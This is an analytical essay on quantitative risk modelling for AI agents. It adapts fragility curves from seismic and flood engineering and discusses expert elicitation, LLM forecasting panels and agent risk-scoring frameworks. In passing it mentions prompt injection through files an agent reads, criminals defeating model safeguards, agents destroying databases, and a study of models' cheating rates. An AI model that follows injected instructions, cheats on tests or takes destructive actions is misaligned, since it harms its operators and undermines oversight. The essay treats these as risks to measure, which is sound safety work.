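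Baker and Cornell advised dropping epsilon and using a constant collapse probability, such as 1/40 or 2/40, at any level of shaking where two or fewer of their 40 recordings made the building collapse. They advised the same when all but one or two recordings caused a collapse. With a single collapse, the logistic curve would depend mostly on that one recording's epsilon, and another set of recordings might give the opposite trend.

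They argue that their rule loses little because the collapse probability at such levels is already close to 0 or 1, so the second variable can change it only a little. That is sensible for a building at one level of shaking but less reassuring for AI systems, because the probability of serious harm may be close to zero in almost every cell, and a difference between 0.001 and 0.02 is important if a million agents are running.

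The rule can easily lead a developer to ignore an important variable. In the invented example of coding agents, the probability of harm was 0.01 with narrow access and 0.20 with broad access. Suppose the developer runs 40 tests, 36 with narrow access and four with broad. The chance of seeing two or fewer harmful runs is about 90%, and in that case the developer would ignore a variable that changes the risk twentyfold. If the developer splits the 40 runs equally, that chance falls to 18%. Here, an equal split helps as much as a much larger budget would.

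A variable dropped under this rule for lack of data may still have an effect. A developer who reports a constant probability should also report how many harmful runs it came from.

### Surfaces fitted from simulations and flood records

Engineers use the term "fragility curve" for a damage function that gives the probability of reaching some level of damage, or "fragility surface" if it has two intensity variables. Even a simple surface can take hundreds of simulations, and Gehl and colleagues used 777 for a two-storey masonry building. They made 20 variants of the building by randomly varying the properties of its masonry, which gave 21 buildings with the original. They ranked 777 real and synthetic ground motions by peak acceleration, divided them into 37 groups of 21, and randomly assigned one motion from each group to each building, so that every building faced both weak and strong shaking.

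The building had no damage in 63% of the simulations and collapsed in 17%. Only 2%, or about 16 runs, ended in slight damage, and the three categories between slight damage and collapse had 5 to 7% each. Gehl and colleagues therefore merged the five damage categories into two. For each of the two, they fitted three coefficients by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed results most probable. So 777 simulations supported a surface of two variables with two levels of damage.

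The second variable improved the predictions only slightly. Gehl and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that the model assigns a higher probability of damage to a randomly chosen damaged building than to an undamaged one. The best single measure of shaking scored 0.988 for collapse and the best pair scored 0.992, while for lighter damage the scores were 0.988 and 0.993. They also cite Rajeev, Franchin and Pinto (2007), who studied a concrete frame and found the improvement negligible compared with the effort of switching to two variables.

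The standard deviation of a fitted surface is an unreliable guide to whether a second variable helps, because it depends on how the modeller writes the variables. Gehl and colleagues rely on it when they conclude that a second variable significantly reduces the scatter. Three of their pairs combine peak acceleration with peak velocity, peak acceleration with the ratio of the two, and peak velocity with the ratio. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so all three pairs describe the same surface. Their accuracy scores for lighter damage are all between 0.991 and 0.992, but their standard deviations are 0.21, 0.35 and 0.13. The accuracy scores are better evidence, and they show a small gain from the second variable.

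Flood researchers have to use the damaged houses they can find. *Multi-variable flood damage modelling with limited data using supervised learning approaches* (Wagenaar, de Jong and Bouwer, 2017) analyses 4,398 usable records from the 1993 flood of the River Meuse in the Dutch province of Limburg. Insurance experts had recorded the damage and the water depth, which had a correlation of only 0.18. Wagenaar and colleagues added the velocity, duration and expected frequency of flooding from a simulation, and the age and size of buildings from the property register, for 11 variables in all. They knew only the postcode of each damaged house, and a postcode covered 1 to 20 buildings. Giving each house the average values for its postcode worked better than guessing which building it was.

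With all 11 variables, the average error on houses outside the training data fell by 20%, from 0.61 to 0.49 of the average damage. A regression tree that used only depth but could fit a curve of any shape had an error of 0.56, so about two-fifths of that gain needed no new variable. The common assumption that damage grows with the square root of depth was wrong for this flood.

Wagenaar and colleagues also tried two Bayesian networks, which store a probability for each combination of the variables that directly affect an outcome. Their errors were 0.63 and 0.61, no better than the simple depth curve. Finer bins soon produced more combinations than there were records, and coarser bins lost detail. Even if each variable had only two bins, 11 variables would make 2,048 combinations, leaving about two records for each. A German study had found that Bayesian networks often beat tree-based models,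 so the result may depend on the data.

Another limitation was that all 4,398 houses were in the same flood. In that flood, damage decreased with depth beyond about 90 centimetres. Wagenaar and colleagues suspect that the deepest water was on low ground that flooded often, where residents were better prepared. After a dike breach, water could be just as deep around people who had never seen a flood, and a model fitted to these houses could underestimate the damage. The test could not reveal this error because the test houses came from the same flood.

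Capability data is similarly limited, because capability differs between models rather than between runs of one model. Kouremetis's 1,518 runs of 22 models therefore supply only 22 values of capability. More runs of the same models would improve the estimate of each model's cheating rate but add hardly any information about how that rate changes with capability.

### Whether an extra variable pays for itself

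Baker expects the two extra coefficients per level to pay for themselves by explaining some of the scatter between recordings. Whether this works depends on two quantities. Let $s$ be the share of the scatter that the second variable explains. Let $d$ be the distance, in standard deviations, between the second variable's average in the sample and its value in the situation that the modeller cares about. Apart from a small cost for the extra coefficient, linear regression changes the number of cases needed by the factor

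$$(1-s)(1+d^2)$$

A factor below 1 means the extra variable reduces the data needed. Baker and Cornell's median p-value of 0.05 for drift, from 40 recordings, implies that epsilon explained about a tenth of the scatter. If the sample's average epsilon matched the site's, $d$ would be zero and 36 recordings would give the same precision as 40 without epsilon.

At the site Haselton and colleagues studied, the typical epsilon was 1.7. If the sample's epsilons averaged zero, an engineer using epsilon would need about 3.5 times as many recordings (0.9 × 3.9) to match the precision of the one-variable estimate. Including epsilon would still be right, because it removes the bias. But it saves data only if the sample's epsilons are already close to those typical of the site, and in that case leaving it out would cause little bias.

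Adding a variable saves even less data when harm is rare. Each test ends in either harm or no harm, so, as with a coin toss, most of the variance in outcomes remains even if the tester knows the exact probability. In the invented example, where 60% of deployed agents have broad access, the type of access explains only 8% of that variance, so a tester who accounts for it needs about 8% fewer runs to estimate the average with the same precision. If both probabilities of harm were ten times smaller, access would explain only 0.7%. A variable can therefore multiply the risk by 20 and still save almost no data. The reason to include it is that it corrects bias and distinguishes one agent from another.

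Baker's argument works best for a result that varies by degree, such as the drift of a building, because each simulation then gives more information than a yes or no. In AISI's simulated network attack, testers can similarly count how many of the 32 steps an agent completes. This count is more informative than whether the agent finished, and it is available even for models that never finish. A second variable such as the token budget could explain much of the scatter in steps completed. The modeller would still have to estimate how the number of steps relates to the probability of harm.

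## What each added variable asks of experts

Tests can show how often an AI agent completes a simulated attack, but not how many criminals will try a real one or how much money each victim will lose. Modellers fill these gaps by elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numbers from experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out such a procedure for AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a ransomware scenario, in which criminals encrypt a small company's files and demand payment. Each expert made 50 estimates, even though capability was the only variable.

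### Five tasks and four numbers

The modeller first breaks the scenario into parameters: the number of gangs, the attempts each gang makes per year, the chance of success at each step of the attack, and the damage from a successful attack. The modeller then sets a baseline for each parameter, meaning its value without AI, mostly from past incidents, and a security expert reviews it.

The modeller then assigns each parameter the benchmark that resembles it most. The ransomware study uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. The tasks in each benchmark must be ranked by difficulty. Cybench already has a ranking, because its developers recorded how long the fastest human team took on each puzzle. For BountyBench, a language model ranks the tasks in four ways, for example by repeatedly picking the easiest task left, and the modeller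 merges the four lists. The modeller picks about five tasks from each ranking, spread from easy to hard.

Each expert then estimates the parameter, assuming that the gang has full access to an AI system and that a given task is the hardest one the system can solve. "Hardest" means that the system solves this task more than nine times in ten, solves everything easier, and usually fails at anything harder. The expert should also infer what else such a system could do, because the gang doesn't need to solve the task itself.

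Each estimate has four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the range contains the true value. After a first round, the experts discuss their disagreements with a moderator. They then give all four numbers again, and they don't have to agree. The modeller fits a probability distribution to each expert's answers and draws thousands of random values from the distributions to get a range of yearly losses.

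Murray and colleagues report that one risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. This is the time needed even though the researchers don't ask about steps with a baseline probability of 85% or more, because AI can hardly raise a probability that high.

In an earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), experts estimated a single parameter, the chance that a gang succeeds in making and deploying malware. Against a baseline of 25%, they put the chance at 30 to 35% with the AI models of early 2025, and at 40 to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest Cybench tasks.

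### What the question leaves out

Only capability changes from one question to the next. In the pilot, the experts estimated the chance of success assuming that the gang already had access to the AI model and could use it however it liked, as a chatbot or through software with tools. The ransomware study also assumes complete access, which a gang might get by defeating a model's safeguards or by modifying a model that anyone can download. No question specifies how much of the attack the AI carries out alone, what tools it has or how long it runs, so the answers trace a single curve across the damage surface, and the curve's exact position is unknown.

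This is easier to defend for misuse than for accidents. A skilled gang would choose the tools and running time that work best, so the curve might follow the surface's upper edge. But the software company chooses its billing agent's settings, and it may want to know how much risk the database password adds, which experts can't estimate unless the question mentions the password.

### From 150 estimates to 4,050

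Murray and colleagues' models often contain tens of parameters. A model with 30 parameters requires 150 estimates to cover five levels of capability. If autonomy, affordances and persistence are added with three levels each, every level of capability splits into 27 combinations, and the total rises to 4,050.

In the pilot, each estimate took 15 minutes: seven and a half to read about the task and give a first answer, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise. The last column of the table is based on that pace.

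| Variables in the question | Estimates per expert | Numbers to supply in two rounds | Hours at the pilot's pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | 150 | 1,200 | 38 |
| Capability and one other | 450 | 3,600 | 113 |
| Capability and two others | 1,350 | 10,800 | 338 |
| All four | 4,050 | 32,400 | 1,013 |

The last row amounts to about 25 weeks of full-time work for each panel member. Experts would speed up after reading the same task description many times, but the pilot's organisers thought that even 15 minutes was too short. Even the ransomware study, which had only ten parameters, would go from 50 estimates to 1,350 if it added the three variables. A modeller covering several pathways needs a separate set of estimates for each.

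Murray and colleagues considered measuring capability with two benchmarks at once. They write that this "squares the effort", since experts would have to judge 25 pairs of levels instead of 5 single levels. They decided to use one benchmark per parameter.

Few people are qualified to do the work. For the ransomware study, the organisers approached 43 security experts and nine agreed. For the pilot they invited 20, and seven answered every question in a two-hour session. Fatigue may already have been a problem at 50 estimates. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) found that the ransomware experts left blank 13% of the cells where they were meant to give reasons for their numbers.

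### Mistakes that more time would not fix

Experts sometimes give answers that contradict each other or the question. One expert in the ransomware study estimated a value three times lower than the baseline, which would mean that AI greatly hinders the criminals. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of capability. In the pilot, two experts gave a lower final estimate for a puzzle that took the fastest team 123 minutes than for one that took 42 minutes. Under the question's rules, a system that can solve the longer puzzle can also solve the shorter one, so the estimate should not fall. One of the two explained that the longer puzzle was tedious and needed less creativity, so the tasks may have been ranked wrongly.

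Such contradictions are easy to spot with five answers in a row. If harm never falls as a variable rises, capability alone gives four pairs of neighbouring levels to compare for each parameter, and all four variables together give 378. A program could check the pairs and send contradictions back to the experts, but consistent answers are not necessarily accurate. Some participants in the pilot felt inclined to raise their estimate for each new task simply because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

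Experts also have little evidence to draw on when nobody has observed the combination of variables they are asked about. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed judgments without earlier data to calibrate on. They can do well on familiar subjects. Murray and colleagues replaced three of the twelve baseline probabilities in a ransomware model with false ones and sent it to a reviewer, who disputed all three. The reviewer knew that some values might be false, but also knew a lot about ordinary ransomware. Nobody has similar experience with a weak model that has run for a year with broad access. Even in the ransomware study, experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs diverged more as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

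Experts also fill in missing details differently. Participants in the pilot asked how good the victim's defences were, how skilled the gang was at using AI, and how long it had. The organisers noticed that they then answered with slightly different assumptions. On the second-hardest task, one of the two expert groups gave estimates of 55 to 60% and the other 33%. The group with the lower estimate argued that real malware work is messier than puzzles and that few people know how to run an AI model in an efficient framework. One of its members wrote that "building LLM tools is still hard". Part of the disagreement was therefore about affordances, although the question was about capability.

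Breaking an attack into small steps can make this worse. An expert may imagine a chatbot when estimating one step and an autonomous agent when estimating the next, and the product of the estimates then doesn't correspond to any attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues reduce the problem by taking all the parameters in each random draw from the same expert, which at least avoids mixing different experts' assumptions.

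Extra variables would help experts, because they have to assume less when a question specifies the tools and running time. An easier option is to describe one deployment in detail and ask only about that. This requires no extra estimates, but the answers apply only to similar deployments.

### Splitting the harm into steps

A modeller can avoid asking experts about all 135 combinations for each parameter by assuming something about how the variables act together. One way is to combine simpler events using rules called gates. An AND gate applies when every event has to happen, as with the steps of a cyber-attack, and multiplies the events' conditional probabilities.

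Suppose the billing agent wipes the customer records only if a confusing situation comes up while it is running, it responds with a destructive command, its permissions let the command through, and nobody stops it. With invented probabilities of 0.3, 0.05, 0.9 and 0.5 for these events, the chance of losing the records is about 0.007. If persistence affects only the first event, capability the second, affordances the third and autonomy the fourth, the expert needs 3 + 5 + 3 + 3 = 14 estimates instead of 135.

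The reduction in estimates is smaller if a variable affects several steps. A more capable agent may find a password that its owner forgot about, so the third probability would depend on capability as well as affordances. That step would then need 15 estimates instead of 3, for a total of 26. An AND gate also treats each step as a complete success or failure, which Murray and colleagues recognise as a limitation. A partly failed break-in can leave traces that make later steps harder.

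An OR gate applies when any one of several causes is enough. If cause $j$ alone would produce the harm with probability $p_j$, the chance of harm from all the causes that are present is

$$P(\text{harm})=1-(1-p_0)\prod_j(1-p_j)$$

where $p_0$, called the leak, covers every cause that the modeller left out. Suppose the records could be lost through the agent's own mistake (0.02), through instructions that an attacker hides in a file the agent reads (0.03), or through a leaked password (0.01). With no leak, the total is 0.059. Three causes can be present or absent in eight combinations, but the expert has to judge only three numbers.

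The formula assumes that the causes work independently, but a skilled attacker might be better at exploiting both the hidden instructions and the password. Attacks that fail one way would then tend to fail the other way too. Murray and colleagues also set the leak to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledge that they may have missed some routes. In the example, a leak of 0.02 would raise the total from 0.059 to 0.078.

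An OR gate is a bad way to combine the four intensity variables themselves, because it can't represent variables that are dangerous only together. In AISI's simulated network attack, only a strong model with a long run succeeded. An expert who judged a strong model alone and a long run alone would give each a probability of about zero, and the gate would wrongly return about zero for the combination.

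Murray and colleagues also use a CHOICE gate for routes that exclude one another. For example, a criminal who smuggles data out through an insider with a USB stick will not risk exposure by also sending it over the network. This gate requires estimates of how often attackers choose each route and how likely each one is to work.

### Ranked scales with weights

In the next method, experts judge the variables' importance instead of the probability of each combination. The modeller places the levels of each variable at even intervals between 0 and 1, so three levels of autonomy become 0.17, 0.5 and 0.83. The expert gives each variable a weight $w_i$, and a program calculates the weighted average:

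$$m=\frac{\sum_i w_i z_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the position of variable $i$ on its scale. The program then puts a bell curve around $m$, cut off at 0 and 1, to represent uncertainty. For each parameter, the expert supplies four weights and the width of the curve, so thirty parameters need 150 judgments, no more than capability alone needed. The modeller also has to decide what probability of harm each part of the scale stands for.

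This method assumes that levels are evenly spaced, although the levels of autonomy and affordances are only rankings. A weighted average also doesn't represent interactions between variables, so these have to come from the conversion into probabilities. Some modellers use a weighted minimum instead, but then the choice of rule affects the result more than the experts' weights do.

Weights are also hard to judge, because no record or experiment shows that affordances matter, say, three times as much as autonomy. Experts can at least estimate the hazard intensity of a few combinations directly and compare their estimates with the formula's results. If they differ, the weights or the rule for combining the variables should change.

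### A base case plus adjustments

Experts can also describe one deployment fully and then say how the risk would change if a single setting were different. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* uses similar questions about the world as a whole. In that study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% assuming that AI models had reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The study's announcement, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, adds that participants gave estimates for various mitigation scenarios.

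With four variables, the modeller would combine the adjustments by multiplying the odds:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\times a_1\times a_2\times a_3\times a_4$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability in the base case, and $a_i$ is the factor by which variable $i$ changes the odds. Each parameter needs 11 estimates: one for the base case, four adjustments for the other levels of capability, and two adjustments for each of the other three variables. Thirty parameters therefore need 330 estimates instead of 4,050.

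This is the logistic curve without interaction terms, so the choice of base case can hide a danger. Suppose the base case is an agent with narrow access and a 1% chance of harm. Broad access multiplies the odds by 5, while longer runs make no difference, because the agent has nothing dangerous to do with the extra time. The formula gives 5% for broad access and long runs together. If long runs multiply the odds by 4 once access is broad, the true figure is 17%.

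One extra judgment for each pair of variables would correct most of this. The six pairs would raise the total to 17 estimates per parameter, or 510 for thirty parameters. But the experts would have to judge how much more the first change matters after the second has been made, which is a harder question, and few of them have seen the combinations involved.

### Panels of language models

If experts' time is the obstacle, the modeller can replace them with language models. Murray and colleagues gave one model five invented profiles, such as a specialist in simulated break-ins, and averaged the five estimates. Lorenz and Fritz imitated the whole expert elicitation, using a language model as moderator and adding a second round. Repeating the ransomware elicitation with GPT-5.1 cost them about 11 dollars and took 11 minutes. At that rate, all 27 combinations of the three further variables would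 cost roughly 300 dollars and take five hours, so the accuracy of the estimates would be a bigger concern than their number.

Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on known quantities. They hid one AI agent's published success rate on a hacking benchmark, showed the panel the other results, and asked for the missing one. Across three benchmarks, the correlation between estimates and true rates ranged from 0.91 to 0.98 for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. The average error ranged from 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other results.

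The panels relied on what they knew about the agents. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. Using that knowledge was sensible, but the drop suggests that a panel would do worse on an unfamiliar combination. The panellists were also overconfident. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

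The harm parameters have no known answers, so model estimates can only be compared with those of human experts. In the pilot's malware question, the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from the higher group by 5.0 points and Opus 4.1 by 12.8. On the ransomware scenario, both model panels came close to the human medians for probabilities but not for quantities. From a baseline of 10 gangs, the human median for the most capable AI was 30, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Opus 4.1's was 175.

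Murray and colleagues, who used Claude Sonnet 4.5, also found close agreement on probabilities, within 6% on average. Their panel's estimates of quantities were up to 70% below the human experts', and its estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times smaller. The panel also broke the rule that estimates should not fall as the AI becomes more capable, and did so more often than the human experts.

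A vague question misleads models as well as people. The worksheet for the ransomware study listed an average payment of 550,000 dollars and a 30% chance that a victim pays. In each of Lorenz and Fritz's panels, four of the five panellists multiplied the two and started from 165,000 dollars, whereas the human experts had started from 550,000. In the discussion round, the only Opus 4.1 panellist with the intended reading noticed that its estimate was an outlier and cut it from 575,000 to 275,000 dollars. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the models' written reasoning and removed the error by rewording the question and running it again. With human experts, a rerun would have meant reconvening the panel.

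Agreement within such a panel is weak evidence that the answer is right. In the ransomware test, profiles running on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and by 0.5 after feedback. The same profile on different models differed by 4.8 points, and feedback barely changed that. Different models can also give similar estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared 241 models with 1,321 AI researchers on the same question. The models' estimates clustered around 10%, while the researchers' varied five times as much, with the middle 90% of their estimates between 0 and 70%. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones. To gauge an estimate's uncertainty, a modeller should use several different base models and look at their first answers, before feedback narrows the differences.

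### Have the panels been tested on combinations?

None of these tests varied capability, autonomy, affordances and persistence together, though a few came near to testing combinations.

The ransomware study includes a surface that shows yearly losses for every pair of scores on Cybench and BountyBench, but no expert or model judged a pair of scores together. Each parameter depended on one benchmark, and the program then multiplied the parameters, so the surface rises the way a product does.

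Murray and colleagues also varied the attacker's skill and the strength of the victim's defences, and their panel's estimates moved in the right direction. This is a useful check on each variable, but estimates that pass it can still be far too low when two dangerous settings coincide.

The BountyBench test involved real differences in affordances. OpenAI's o3 model, at its high reasoning setting, fixed 90% of the vulnerabilities when it ran in OpenAI's own coding tool, but 35% in a research agent that could only run terminal commands. The gap was much smaller for exploiting the vulnerabilities, at 47.5% against 37.5%. The benefit of better tools depended on the task, and the panels had to account for that to predict a missing score. They did fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.71 within each type of task. But Lorenz and Fritz hid only one score at a time, so the panels could always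 see how the same model and tools had done on the other two types of task. The scores also measure success at tasks rather than harm.

The closest test of estimating combinations of variables was about sea level. Lorenz and Fritz used two panels of AI models to repeat a 2019 study in which human experts estimated how much three ice sheets would add to the sea by four future years under low and high warming, a total of 24 combinations. For 2050 under high warming, both panels gave a median of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human figure of 120. For 2300 under high warming, the panels' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. The panels were least reliable at the extreme combinations, which matter most in a catastrophe model. The 2019 study was also public before the models' training ended, which may have helped them in a way that would not carry over to estimates about AI agents.

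A better test could use existing data. AISI has run several models on the same 32-step attack with several token budgets. A modeller could show a panel some of the results, hide the rest, and ask how many steps a given model would complete on a given budget. If the panel had seen strong models only with short runs and long runs only with weak models, its error in predicting a strong model's long run would show how well it can judge a combination that nobody has tried.

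## Ways to reduce the number of variables

A full damage surface for capability, autonomy, affordances and persistence requires each expert to make 135 estimates for every parameter in a risk model. Modellers have four main ways to cut that number, each of which assumes that some differences between AI systems don't matter.

| Method | What the expert estimates | Estimates per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- |
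| Full damage surface | Harm at every combination | 135 |
| Four deployment profiles | Harm at five capability levels in each profile | 20 |
| A multiplier for each of five release conditions | Harm at five capability levels, plus four multipliers | 9 |
| Composite index | Harm at five levels of the index | 5 |
| Capability alone, in matched tests | Harm at five capability levels | 5 |

These counts leave out the work of choosing an index's weights and of finding out how often each profile or release condition occurs.

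### A flood index based on the physics of damage

Lazzarin, Viero and colleagues (2022), in *Flood damage functions based on a single physics- and data-based impact parameter*, combine the depth and velocity of water into one number:

$$W=\left(\frac{Y}{Y_W}\right)^{\alpha}\left(1+\beta\,\frac{U^2}{gY}\right)$$

Here $Y$ is the depth, $U$ is the velocity, $g$ is the acceleration of gravity and $Y_W$ is a reference depth. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on what the flood might damage. $W$ measures the water's depth when $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, its energy when $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, and its force when $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=2$.

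Moving water topples people and carries off cars by pushing on them, so Lazzarin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 2 for both. For people, they used the body's weight and buoyancy, the drag of the water and the grip of the feet to calculate when an adult would start to slide. This gave a $\beta$ between 3 and 7, and they chose 4 to fit published experiments with people standing in flowing water. Slow floods damage buildings mainly by wetting them, so for buildings they set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.3.

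The table applies their constants to water half a metre deep.

| Exposed to the flood | $Y_W$ (metres) | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $W$ in still water | $W$ at 2 metres per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 1.25 | 2 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Vehicle | 0.9 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Building | 3.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The movement of the water quadruples $W$ for an adult but increases it by only a quarter for a building. Under the damage function for adults, this raises the chance of losing one's balance from about 0.1% to 65%. The three rows need different constants, so even a good index covers only one kind of damage.

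An index loses no information about damage if any two events with the same score do the same damage. A modeller can check this by comparing a deep, slow flood with a shallow, fast one that has the same $W$. The index for people does well on this check, because adults in experiments reached the limit of their stability at one value of $W$ across many different speeds.

The evidence for buildings is weaker. Lazzarin and colleagues compared their index $W$ with INSYDE, a computer model that adds up the repair costs of each part of a house, and found an $R^2$ of 0.95. However, they had fitted $W$ to INSYDE's output, so this result shows that $W$ summarises INSYDE well but does not test whether it predicts real damage. Despite the close fit, $W$ did not capture how damage in INSYDE changes with velocity.

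Older flood indices have less physics behind them. One adds 0.5 to velocity and multiplies the sum by depth, and it rates still water as an extreme danger to people only when the water is at least five metres deep. Another multiplies depth by velocity, which gives still water a score of zero at any depth, so its users add separate limits on depth and speed. In water 20 centimetres deep, a rise in speed from 3.0 to 3.1 metres per second leaves the danger "low" on the first index but moves it from "low" to "extreme" on the second. Lazzarin and colleagues regard added limits like these as a symptom of a weak physical basis.

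### AI agent scores with judged weights

In the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, an assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, system reach and persistence. The framework averages the scores, but a 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the top risk tier regardless of the average.

The average never affects the tier. Unless a separate rating of autonomy raises it, an agent's tier depends only on its highest score on any dimension, with 1 giving the lowest tier, 2 the middle and 3 the top. More than 99% of the 531,441 possible sets of scores are in the top tier. Real agents won't be spread evenly over those sets, but none of the framework's seven example agents is in the lowest tier. Even a tool that only suggests code to a programmer is in the middle tier.

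Different assessors can also place the same agent in different tiers, and the framework acknowledges that scoring is subjective. It describes transaction agents as executing purchases and payments, and its scale gives a 3 for full authority to execute transactions. Yet its example transaction agent scores 1, the score for systems that only read or advise. A 3 would have moved the agent from the middle tier to the top.

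None of the twelve dimensions measures capability, so a company could install a much stronger model without changing the agent's tier. Narayanan and Nagaraj's materiality score, which combines impact, autonomy and tools, also leaves out capability. They handle it separately. Whenever an agent's underlying model changes, they suspend the agent until it passes its tests again.

Narayanan and Nagaraj chose their weights by judgement. They gave impact times autonomy a weight of 0.6, but any weight from 0.5 to 0.7 leaves all 17 of their invented agents in the same tiers, provided the cut-offs stay at the same percentages of the maximum score. At 0.4, two agents change tiers, with the one that indexes logs rising to the middle tier and one that reports on a bank's capital dropping out of the top tier. Stable tiers can still be wrong, and there is no record of losses to check them against.

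Testers could find out what a combined score misses by comparing how often two agents with the same score cause harm. An insurer could make the same comparison with its claims and use the results to improve the weights, but only if it has kept the scores on the separate dimensions and not just an overall tier. *AURA* stores these separate scores alongside its overall score.

Scores like these are adequate for deciding which of a company's agents to review first, where a false alarm wastes a few hours. They are a poor basis for pricing because a tier does not correspond to any probability of loss. They are also risky for comparing two systems because which one is more hazardous can depend on the pathway, as it did for system P, which was strong but sealed, and system Q, which was middling.

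### Fixed deployment profiles

A modeller can instead describe a few typical deployments in detail and estimate damage as a function of capability separately for each. Coding agents already have settings that could define such deployments. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, recommends three approval modes for tools that developers use themselves, citing Google's Gemini CLI. In "plan" mode the agent can read but not change anything, in "default" mode it asks before risky actions, and in "YOLO" mode it acts without asking. For shared or automated use, the study recommends a sandbox enforced by the operating system.

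ARC's designers also list four deployment models for coding assistants:

- a tool that only suggests code
- an agent that edits files with approval
- an agent that works for 30 minutes or more and may skip approvals
- an agent connected to live systems

They use this list only to help assessors choose an autonomy level, but it could replace autonomy, affordances and persistence in a hazard model, because each entry fixes a rough combination of the three. The entries overlap, so a modeller would need a rule for classifying an agent that is connected to live systems and runs for hours. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, gives a broader list, from chatbots that only advise to agents that control machinery.

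With four profiles, a risk model that has 30 parameters needs 600 estimates from each expert. At the pace of the malware pilot, these would take 150 hours, compared with about 1,000 for all four variables. Experts may also find the questions easier because each describes a deployment they can picture.

Profiles also make a model easy to update when usage changes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions, is now the default on most individual and team plans. Enterprise and API users still have to turn it on, though Anthropic plans to change that. A modeller with an "asks first" profile and an "automatic review" profile only has to change the share of agents in each.

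Profiles omit the variation within each one. *Harness Engineering* describes a coding agent, Mistral Vibe, with four layers of permissions: rules for all tools, rules for particular tools, rules for the current session, and requests to the user. Two agents in the same nominal mode could therefore have very different access. Testers can measure the effect of this variation by running the most and least restrictive settings a profile allows. If the probability of harm is 0.01 at one setting and 0.03 at the other, the profile probably needs splitting.

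A profile may also need a damage function for each pathway. The programmer Simon Willison distinguishes accidental damage, such as an agent clearing a live database, from prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. He worries more about prompt injection. A mode that prevents most accidents may do little against a determined attacker.

Profiles suit insurance pricing better than the other methods. Zhu argues that premiums should depend on what an agent has permission to do, such as moving money, contacting outsiders or changing live systems. Zhu also warns that companies may relax their monitoring once they have cover. The border between two profiles gives a company another reason to describe its agent as the safer kind, so an insurer has to be able to check the description. Checking is easier if the agent's permissions are in a separate policy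 file, as *Harness Engineering* recommends, because an auditor can read the file without studying the rest of the program.

A regulator could also set a different capability limit for each profile. Profiles are less useful for comparing two agents in the same profile, because capability is the only variable in the model that could distinguish them.

### One multiplier for each release condition

Anterola and colleagues first estimate the yearly harm from AI-assisted cybercrime if anyone can use a model through a public interface. They then multiply it by a factor for each other release condition:

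$$E[H_r]=s_r\times E[H_{\text{public}}]$$

Here $H_r$ is the harm under release condition $r$, and $s_r$ is the multiplier, which is 1 for a public interface. They set $s_r$ to 2 for a model that anyone can download, because users can copy the model and remove its safeguards. For a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, they calculate 68 billion dollars of added harm a year with a public interface and 136 billion with free downloads. They present the multipliers as targets for auditors to check.

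The formula assumes that a release condition changes the harm by the same factor at every level of capability. The table tests this assumption with invented figures, in millions of dollars a year. Suppose restricting a model to vetted customers prevents 99% of the harm that unskilled criminals would do with it, but only 80% of the harm from skilled ones, who can set up a front company. Skilled criminals get no help from a weak model but a great deal from a strong one.

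| Model | Harm by unskilled criminals, public | Harm by skilled criminals, public | Total, public | Total, vetted customers only | Estimate with a multiplier of 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 200 | 20 | 220 | 6 | 2.2 |
| Strong | 300 | 100 | 400 | 23 | 4 |

A modeller who applied the weak model's multiplier of 0.01 to the strong model would underestimate the harm almost sixfold.

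The detailed figures in Anterola and colleagues' appendix have the same property. Their multiplier for vetted access ranges from 0.1% for the least skilled attackers to 9% for those at the level of a state. Weighted by the harm each group does, the overall multiplier is 0.31% for a model that cannot complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack. It is 0.37% for a model at the level of GPT-5.5 and 0.47% for one at the level of Mythos Preview. The overall multiplier rises because a larger share of the harm comes from criminals who are harder to keep out. Using 0.31% for Mythos Preview would understate the harm under vetted access by about a third. All the inputs are guesses, so the true effect could be much larger or smaller.

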